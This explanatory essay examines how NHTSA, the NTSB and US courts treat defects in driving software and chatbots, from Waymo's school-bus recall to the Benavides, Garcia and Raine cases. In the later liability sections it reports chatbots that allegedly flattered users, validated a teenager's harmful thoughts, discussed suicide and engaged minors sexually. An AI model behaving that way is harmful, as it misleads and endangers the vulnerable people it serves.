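Reports of cars passing school buses continued after Waymo updated its fleet. According to Government Technology, Austin's school district complained in a letter that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 cars. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, and the agency wants to determine what caused them.

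That majority is weaker evidence than it sounds. The recalled software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025. Between then and the opening of the query, schools were in session for perhaps 36 weeks. If cars had passed buses equally often throughout, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. Had the fix prevented two thirds of them, 57% still would have:

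(36 × 1/3) / (9 + 36 × 1/3) = 12/21 ≈ 57%

So one would expect a majority after the fix whether the fix did nothing or helped a good deal. Waymo's fleet also grew over the same period, which weakens the inference further. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it, and how many of those times they passed the bus.

The public cannot make this comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have improved and "have received no citations since March". The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because someone has to notice a violation before a citation can be issued, and the first event that Waymo identified in 2025 did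 not lead to one.

Still, a fix that prevents two thirds of the incidents may not be an adequate remedy. School buses with flashing lights are common on weekdays and the rule for them is simple, so Waymo can't easily argue that the remaining cases are too strange to train or program for. The remedy for those cases depends on why they happened. The courtesy towards priority vehicles may still override the duty to stop in some situations. The cars may sometimes fail to recognise the lights or the stop arm, and then a condition that depends on recognising them would do nothing. Or a later release may have brought back the behaviour that the August release first produced. Waymo would have to repair a different part of the software in each case, and might need to retrain a model in one and restore a line of code in another.

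### Is the behaviour the defect, or only a symptom?

Recall law has arguably adapted well to driving software. Under the Safety Act, NHTSA can describe what the car did and ask the company to stop that behaviour, without finding the faulty weight or line of code. In the school bus case, this led Waymo to update its whole fleet within two months of the first known event, before anybody had been hurt. Waymo could reach all its cars itself, whereas a recall of truck wheels depends on thousands of owners visiting a garage.

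NHTSA has since applied the approach to conduct that is harder to define. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intended its cars to behave in such places. In October it also took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, of which NHTSA estimates there are 1,000, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner sent links to three videos. NHTSA has recorded no crashes in that case and has not decided whether to grant the petition. But the speed limit gives it a clear standard, which it lacks for caution near a school.

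The opposing view is that each filing patches a symptom. The freeway recalls are the best evidence for this. In June Waymo recalled its cars for entering construction zones on freeways, and in November for entering closed freeway lanes, some of which were closed for construction. These were filed as two separate defects. They may well have a common cause, such as a planner that still ranks other hazards above cones, but we can't tell from the blank field or the press accounts of the later filing. A company that defines a defect by the situation where it appeared can also treat its next appearance as a new defect. With school buses, NHTSA treated the later incidents as a possible failure of the old remedy, which puts more pressure on Waymo to explain them.

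This criticism goes too far if it rests only on the blank field. Waymo described the school-bus problem under "description of the defect", and its account there of the two interacting features gives much of the cause. The pole recall is similar. These descriptions do not explain how the behaviour got through the company's tests, whether the August release contained a retrained model or new code, or whether anyone had tested that release on a stopped school bus with its lights flashing.

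On balance, the behaviour is enough to justify a recall, because waiting for a cause would leave dangerous cars on the road. Judging the remedy is harder without the cause. If cars stop passing school buses for a month, Waymo may have corrected the prediction method, or it may have added an exception that works until the next release changes what the exception depends on. Only someone who knows the cause can choose tests that distinguish the two. NHTSA could therefore let a company leave the cause blank when it first files, but require the company to state it before treating the remedy as complete. Waymo might object that this would reveal its designs to competitors, but NHTSA already keeps the number of school-bus incidents confidential and could do the same with the technical details.

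## How accident boards state the cause when nothing malfunctioned

Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates, even when every part worked. The NTSB cannot leave the cause field blank, as Waymo could on its recall forms.

An NTSB report sets out the facts, draws numbered findings from them, and ends with a probable cause, any contributing factors and recommendations. The agency's investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and the law bars anyone suing for damages from using its reports as evidence. The NTSB does not decide whether a product is defective. It has no enforcement powers (Education Week, 2026), so a manufacturer may ignore its recommendations. But it can criticise a design after a single crash, whereas NHTSA needs a pattern of failures, or at least a known hazard, before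 it can order a recall.

The facts a board reports can also show that the software was not at fault. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden the software by pressing hard on the accelerator.

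### Williston and Mountain View

The NTSB found that the Tesla's automation in the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". NHTSA had treated the same limit as a reason to find no defect. The NTSB left that limit out of the probable cause, and listed the car's "operational design" only as contributing to the driver's overreliance on Autopilot, not directly to the crash.

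The NTSB used "operational design" to mean where Autopilot would run and how it checked on the driver. The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of that trip, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

The NTSB therefore asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether drivers are paying attention. It did not ask Tesla to train its detector on the sides of trailers. For crossing traffic, it repeated an older recommendation that new vehicles broadcast their positions to one another by radio.

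Keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic would have prevented its use at Williston, regardless of what its detector had learned. But Tesla was not required to do this. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot was in another fatal collision with a semi-truck, in Delray Beach, Florida. That five-mile stretch of highway had about 34 intersections and private driveways. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that the NTSB again counted Autopilot's unsuitability for the road as a contributing factor.

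In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California. It entered the gore, the paved wedge between the through lanes and an exit, and hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph. The driver died. This time the probable cause, in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, begins with the car. Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations", and the driver did not respond because he relied too much on it and was probably playing a game on his phone. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash itself, a more direct link than at Williston. The wording may be stronger because Autopilot steered the car into a hazard, whereas at Williston it failed to react to one.

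The NTSB then asked NHTSA to add common obstacles to the government's tests of collision-avoidance systems. The recommendation, quoted in NHTSA (2020), lists "traffic safety hardware" and "cross-traffic vehicle profiles", so it also covers the Williston truck. The NTSB also asked NHTSA, which has the power to decide whether there is a defect, to evaluate Autopilot and make sure that Tesla corrected any safety defects.

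### Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concerns a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, but the software kept changing its classification of her. At 39 mph, its speed at impact, a car travels nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in about 22 metres with hard braking. Driving software commonly uses an object's class to predict its path, since a vehicle will probably stay in its lane while a pedestrian may walk across it. If the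 class keeps changing, the predicted path can change too.

Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's documents that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that the car's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. As contributing factors it named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB listed neither the unstable classification nor the missing allowance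 for jaywalkers. Its finding covers them only indirectly, in that a better risk assessment might have caught them.

Visual Expert, a site on human perception, objects that the NTSB named only the operator in its probable cause. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, gave this objection some support at the meeting where the board voted. He called the actions of both the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", meaning Uber's safety culture. Yet the board named the operator's actions as the probable cause and listed Uber's safety culture only as a contributing factor.

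The NTSB could defend its probable cause by citing its finding, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but the software had time too. The recommendations fit Sumwalt's view better than they fit the probable cause. According to ISHN, a safety magazine, they went to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and an association of motor vehicle administrators. In one, the board asked NHTSA to require a safety plan from any company that wants to test such cars on public roads, and to review the plan before testing begins.

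### Two Fords that did not brake

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 75 mph without braking, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Ford using the system hit two stopped cars at 72 mph, also without braking, in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

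Two features of the cars help explain this. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores any vehicle the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this rule because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridge supports for stopped cars, and sudden braking is dangerous for the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the rule. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it required high confidence from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia, the combined system registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to request braking.

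The San Antonio finding lists as a contributing factor the car's "inability" to "detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead". The word fits a limit of perception, but it is an odd one for a rule that Ford chose. The two also need different repairs. Ford could make the cruise control respond at higher speeds, though it would then brake falsely more often, or keep BlueCruise below 65 mph, where the rule does not apply. Better perception might need new sensors or more training.

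For Philadelphia, the NTSB named the driver's alcohol impairment and distraction, her speed, and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. It did not list detection as a cause, although the same model of car had also failed to brake there. The emphasis probably differs because the NTSB had concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or to reduce the severity of the crash.

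The NTSB compared the crashes with the tests that safety organisations used when Ford built the cars. None of those tests involved a stopped car at more than about 50 mph, and the NTSB called the failure to respond "not unexpected". It did not examine whether such cameras and radar can detect a stationary car at night and at highway speed, and a lack of tests at 75 mph does not show what a car can do at that speed. Ford provided better evidence when it told investigators that it would not expect current systems to react in those conditions.

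The NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, allow less speeding and monitor drivers better. BlueCruise judges whether drivers are paying attention by where they are looking. The Philadelphia driver was probably holding her phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone look at a phone in that position, the car recorded that he was looking through the windshield.

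On detection, the NTSB pointed to a federal standard that, from September 2029, will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had begun braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would have fallen from about 76% to less than 1%.

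| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors | A recommendation that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver inattentive | A design that allowed long inattention and use on unsuitable roads | Restrict the system to suitable conditions |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations"; driver distracted | Ineffective driver monitoring | Test cars against common road obstacles |
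| Tempe, 2018 | Operator distracted | Uber's safety management; the pedestrian; state oversight | Require safety plans before road tests |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Driver distracted | The car's inability to detect and respond; where the Honda had stopped | Set maximum speeds that match what the system can do |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Driver impaired and distracted | Speeding; Ford's poor integration of its speed control | Limit speeding while BlueCruise is on |

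Only at Mountain View does the probable cause include something the automation did. None of the five statements mentions training data.

### Does "system limitations" explain anything?

The phrase "due to system limitations" would fit any crash in which the automation made a mistake, because every system that fails has some limitation. It resembles the explanation in a Molière play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. An engineer at Tesla could not tell from the phrase what to change.

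To prevent accidents, however, the NTSB only needs a cause specific enough to act on. A government test with a crash cushion in the road would expose a car that steers into one, whether because of a gap in the training data or a badly chosen rule. Better driver monitoring would help in either case. The Delray Beach crash also suggests that vagueness is not always the obstacle, since it happened despite the quite specific recommendation on suitable roads that followed a similar crash in Williston.

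This reply is enough to support recommendations about how people use and test a system, but not to choose a repair to the steering itself. Autopilot may have followed a worn lane marking, which might call for better markings or more reliance on maps. Or it may have been trained on too few examples of lanes that divide, which might call for new training data.

Days before the crash, Autopilot had steered left towards the same spot and the driver had corrected it, according to The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times. Investigators can try to reproduce an error that recurs in one place, first with the original markings and then with fresh ones.

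Accident boards may also lack the evidence to state the cause more exactly. After the Williston crash, only Tesla could retrieve the car's data. The BlueCruise module in the Ford that crashed in Philadelphia kept only two seconds of data from before the crash. The NTSB has asked for standard recording requirements since 2017, but the regulator has not set them. Even a complete recording would show only what the car sensed and did, not why its model responded that way.

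### The wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's current investigation of Waymo, HWY26FH007, involves a different kind of supervisor, a remote assistance agent. The preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped on 12 January for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the agent, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

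The car stopped and moved off only after an agent gave it a wrong answer, so the priority rule behind Waymo's recall does not explain this event. If the NTSB follows the approach it took in Tempe, it will name the agent's mistake as the probable cause and Waymo's procedures as contributing factors. It could instead start with the design, which let one wrong answer send the car past a bus whose stop arms were still out. The first wording suggests training the agents better, while the second suggests asking a second agent or keeping the car still until the stop arms retract.

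The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Talk 1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the agency has added an incident from 25 March to the investigation. The agent's error in January may be unrelated to that incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 at the earliest.

### A model sentence, tried on Tempe

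A board could describe a failure as trained in this form:

> The probable cause was that [the system], working as its developers had trained and programmed it, [did something harmful] in [a situation], because of [a gap in its data, objective, rules or specification]. [The safeguard] did not prevent the harm because [reason].

For Tempe, it would read:

> The probable cause was that Uber's test car, working as its developers had trained and programmed it, did not brake in time for a woman walking a bicycle across the road, because its software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. The operator did not prevent the collision because she was looking at her phone, and Uber had no adequate way to keep operators attentive.

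This makes the operator part of the probable cause rather than all of it. It also shows that "as trained" describes only part of what happened. The people who wrote or specified the software left out any allowance for jaywalkers. The unstable classification may have come from a trained model, but the published accounts do not establish whether its training data included too few people with bicycles at night, and an honest board would have to say it did not know.

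The facts above also cannot prove the "because". To test it, investigators could replay the car's sensor data with Herzberg's class fixed as "pedestrian" from the first detection. If the software then braked in time, the changing classification was a cause. If the software still predicted, because there was no crosswalk, that she would stay out of the road, a steadier classifier would not have saved her.

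A probable cause that included the software would lead naturally to a recommendation that Uber test its cars with people crossing in unexpected places. The NTSB's actual wording led to a broader recommendation, that a regulator review a safety plan before any company's cars go on the road. Such a plan might also reveal an omission that has not yet killed anyone, such as a car that makes no allowance for wheelchairs. Uber's inadequate risk assessment should therefore stay in the finding as a contributing factor, even if the software moves into the probable cause.

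## US product liability for learned behaviour

People who sue over a crash cannot use the NTSB's statement of probable cause as evidence, so they have to prove for themselves that the product was defective. In the United States this is mainly a matter of state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. It describes three kinds of defect:

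- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design.
- A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

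Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, so a maker has to pay even if it took every possible care. Courts often call liability for design and warning defects strict too, but in those cases they weigh the risk against the cost and drawbacks of reducing it, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Someone hurt by a failure as trained would therefore much prefer to call it a manufacturing defect.

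### Which design did the maker intend?

Suppose a car in Maine hits a moose because its training data contained no moose, and a passenger is hurt. The program ran properly and the weights match the master copy, but the manufacturer promised in its brochure that the car would brake for large animals. Whether the car departed from its intended design depends on what the court takes that design to be.

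| If the intended design is | The moose car | An example of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Matches it | Someone alters the program in one car |
| The training recipe (data, objective and procedure) | Matches it | A script skips a folder of photographs that the engineers meant to use |
| The released weights | Matches them | A failing disk corrupts the file in one car |
| The promised behaviour | Departs from it | The car breaks any promise, for whatever reason |

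The passenger has a manufacturing claim only if the product is judged against its promised behaviour. That claim would be very strong, because she would not have to show that anybody could have built a better detector. But the maker would then be strictly liable for almost every mistake its product made, and design-defect law would rarely be needed. Warranty law already holds sellers to specific promises. In manufacturing cases, courts usually compare the product with the maker's own plans or with other units from the same line. The released weights fit that practice best, because they are what the factory copies.

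The defect is harder to classify if engineers collected 5,000 pictures of moose but a script left them out of training. Every car would have the same weights and the same blind spot. A court that treats the weights as the design would call this a design defect. A court that treats the intended training recipe as the design would find a manufacturing defect across the whole fleet, as it would if a foundry mixed the alloy wrongly for an entire production run. The recipe seems the better standard here because the engineers had decided to include the pictures. That standard would not help an injured passenger if nobody had thought of moose, or if the engineers used the right data and got a poor model by chance, since one recipe can produce many models.

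Manufacturing-defect claims over Autopilot have done badly so far. A California jury rejected one in 2023. The judge in the Benavides case, which led to a $242 million verdict against Tesla, dismissed another before trial.

### Proving a defect without finding it

Under Section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may infer that a product was defective without evidence of a specific defect, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The usual example is a new car whose steering locks.

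In 2013 a federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to software. An elderly driver's lawyers claimed that her Toyota had accelerated by itself. The judge let the claim go to trial even though the lawyers' experts had found weaknesses in the software that controlled the throttle, but not the particular error behind her crash.

This seems well suited to neural networks, where even the engineers may be unable to say which weight caused a failure. If a new car drives into a parked fire engine in daylight, a jury could infer that the car was defective without hearing any evidence about its training data. The passenger in the moose car has a harder case. She must first persuade the court that missing a moose is ordinarily the result of a defect, and not one of the errors that a non-defective detector occasionally makes. She must also address other explanations, such as mud on the camera.

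Section 3 fits chatbots even less well. A locked steering wheel is obviously a failure because everyone knows what steering is for. A chatbot that answers a desperate person warmly and at length is doing much of what people use it for, and a jury would need an account of what it should have written instead.

### What ordinary users expect

Under an older test, from the Restatement (Second), a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court kept this test in 2015 and refused to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design. In California, plaintiffs can rely on consumer expectations where everyday experience is enough to judge the product. They can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof is especially important when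 only the maker has the training data.

The best-known lawsuits over Autopilot, feeds and chatbots arose in these two states, so the Restatement's requirement of an alternative design has mattered less in those cases than its prominence in textbooks might suggest.

Advertising can raise buyers' expectations. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the judge in the Benavides case mentioned a 2016 Tesla commercial in which viewers learn that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". A jury that has seen the commercial may well think an ordinary buyer would expect the car to stop by itself.

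*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents of Adam Raine rely on this test too, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Once everybody knows that chatbots flatter people, however, ordinary users may come to expect it, which would make the flattery harder to call a defect under this test. Users can also expect more than any maker can achieve. Someone who has never used a driver-assistance system, for example, may expect it to miss nothing.

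### An alternative design for a model

A plaintiff who does have to prove an alternative design for a learned system can propose a change to the data, the objective, the surrounding software or the permitted use. The maker of the moose car could have added pictures of moose to the data, raised the training penalty for missing an animal, fitted a separate heat sensor that applies the brakes, or switched the system off at dusk in moose country.

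The Restatement lets a plaintiff use expert testimony, without a working prototype, to show that an alternative design was practical when the maker sold the product. Such testimony is fairly reliable for a saw guard, because an engineer can see what the guard would do. An expert who testifies that training a detector on more pictures of moose would have helped is closer to guessing, since retraining changes all the weights and may make the detector worse at something else.

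The passenger's expert could get better proof by training ten models with the original recipe and ten more with pictures of moose added, changing only the random seed within each set, and playing the recording of the crash to all twenty. If one of the first ten brakes in time and eight of the second ten do, the missing pictures probably made the difference. If six of the first ten brake in time, the data were good enough, and the maker's mistake was to choose a poor model without testing it on moose. The expert also has to check whether adding the pictures causes new errors, because a detector that recognises moose but brakes for twice as many shadows might cause more injuries than it prevents.

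Few plaintiffs could afford this even if a court ordered the maker to hand over its data and code. Filters and limits on use are much cheaper to test because they leave the model unchanged, which probably explains why so many lawsuits focus on them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That is good evidence that OpenAI could have built such a block, but weaker evidence that the block would have worked, since suicidal intent in a long conversation is probably harder to recognise than a request for song lyrics.

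Filters also make mistakes. If 1,000 of a million conversations are dangerous, a filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 900 dangerous conversations and flag 9,990 harmless ones, about 11 for every dangerous one it catches. These false alarms do little harm if the filter only displays the number of a crisis line, but if it ends the conversation, it cuts off thousands of people who had done nothing worrying, and perhaps some who badly needed to talk.

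It is also usually harder to show what a safer design would have changed in a conversation than in a crash. A moose will be in the road whatever the car's detector reports, so an expert can replay the recording up to the moment when the car should have braked. If a different chatbot had given a different first reply, the user would have written something else next, and the rest of the record would no longer apply. An expert can test whether a safer model would have answered particular messages better, but cannot replay the months of conversation that would have followed.

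### What legal scholars propose

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed an influential approach to liability for automated vehicles. He argues that if a programming bug or a hacker causes a crash, the vehicle has malfunctioned and the maker should be strictly liable. If the system was working as it should, he treats the crash as a design issue. He defines the design by how the whole fleet drives, because the vehicles learn from shared experience and all drive the same way. A maker would meet its duty if tests before sale showed the vehicle was at least twice as safe as an ordinary car. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them what the car costs to insure.

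This would give makers and courts a clear standard and stop plaintiffs from second-guessing every manoeuvre. But a good average can hide a specific weakness. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them with moose, and the automated fleet has 40, ten of them with moose. The fleet would pass Geistfeld's test because it is two and a half times as safe overall, even though it hits twice as many moose. If 5,000 pictures would have fixed this, the injured passenger has a reasonable alternative design in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to see why safety on other roads should defeat her claim.

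In 2018, Ryan Abbott argued for judging what the computer did instead of how its maker designed it. Where computers are safer than people, a court would ask whether a reasonable person would have done the same, and later perhaps whether a reasonable computer would have. This test avoids the question of what design the maker intended. It suits chatbots fairly well, because most jurors have some idea of how a decent person would answer a frightened teenager, but it is less useful for a collision with a moose, which a careful driver might also have had.

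Bryan Choi argued in 2019 that because complex software will always contain errors, courts should ask how well a product limits the harm when it fails, as they already ask whether a car protects its passengers in a collision. In the same year, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that once highly automated vehicles are common, their manufacturers should pay for injuries that arise from using them, whether or not anyone can show a defect. That would work for cars because a collision is easy to identify. It would be harder to apply to chatbots, where the hardest part is often deciding whether the product had anything to do with the injury.

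### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal. Autopilot was on. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

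The jury put two thirds of the blame on McGee and a third on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account from the defence side, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

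The claims that reached the jury concerned design and warnings. Like NHTSA in its 2023 recall, the plaintiffs mostly took the limits of the car's perception as given and challenged what Tesla had built around the perception system. The verdict therefore decides very little about how well a trained detector has to perform.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a broader objection by business groups, that the verdict imposes a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court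 agreed, an injured person could hardly rely on an alternative design that no competitor sells. This would seriously limit claims about learned systems, because competitors often train on similar data and share the same gaps.

### Feeds and chatbots

Lawsuits over feeds and chatbots combine complaints about what a model learned, features that programmers added by hand, and what the company told its customers. Each kind of complaint needs different proof and faces different defences.

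| Case | Learned behaviour | Features and filters | Warnings and age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | The verdict does not separate out the ranking of posts | Autoplay and similar features | Failure to warn |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Sexual conversations; remarks about suicide | No way to report problems or exclude indecent content | No check of users' ages; failure to warn |
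| Raine v. OpenAI | Validation of harmful thoughts | No block on conversations about self-harm | Failure to warn |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Flattery, delusions, dangerous medical advice | Safeguards that are easy to get around | Claims of safety; age ratings |

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of the social media cases to reach a verdict. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in damages, plus another $3 million in punitive damages. Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July.

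The jury did not find a product defect, though many people describe this as a verdict against "addictive algorithms". In 2023 Judge Kuhl had thrown out the product liability claims in this group of cases and kept the negligence claims. In her June 2026 ruling, quoted in The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Autoplay is one such feature, and it can work without a trained model. An engagement objective is harder to judge without looking at content, because it mainly changes which posts people see.

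Another trial might have addressed the point. Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict in Social Media Addiction* said the next one would start on 27 July. But Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state.

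The Garcia case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Character Technologies argued the app was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions" within it. She also allowed claims that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped to build its models into the app.

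Judge Conway's distinction between design and expression is sensible for a missing age check but harder to apply to the model itself. One of the design choices she listed was that the company had programmed its characters to use human mannerisms. A chatbot's mannerisms consist of words that a trained model produces, so they seem to be both design and expression. The ruling leaves open whether a learned tendency counts as one or the other.

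Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats Garcia as confirming that courts are extending their analysis of product design from social media to AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, is more sceptical and suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The court decided only that the mother's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will hear the evidence.

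In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still pending, the Raines plead design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Their other three counts are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and the harm Adam himself suffered.

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among them. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

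On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. These are chiefly consumer-protection suits, so the states can largely avoid the puzzle about intended design. They have to show that OpenAI misled people about how ChatGPT behaves, and it matters little whether a bug, a training objective or bad luck caused that behaviour.

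The states also complain about the training. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. The flattering update of April 2025 supports part of this, since the training reward included user ratings. OpenAI can reply that it withdrew the update within days and that its own specification discouraged flattery. The states want penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change the product.

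Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI pleads product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). California sued in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### Speech, Section 230 and the user's own choices

Companies argue that the First Amendment protects what their models write and how their feeds rank posts. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI model.

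A company weakens its claim that the harmful words were its speech if it insists that nobody chose them. A plaintiff who insists that training was meant to produce those words strengthens the design claim, but also makes the words look more like a message from the company.

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. Judge Kuhl held that it did not cover the companies' own design choices, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) and The American Bazaar. Meta replied that the plaintiff's theory was an improper way around the law.

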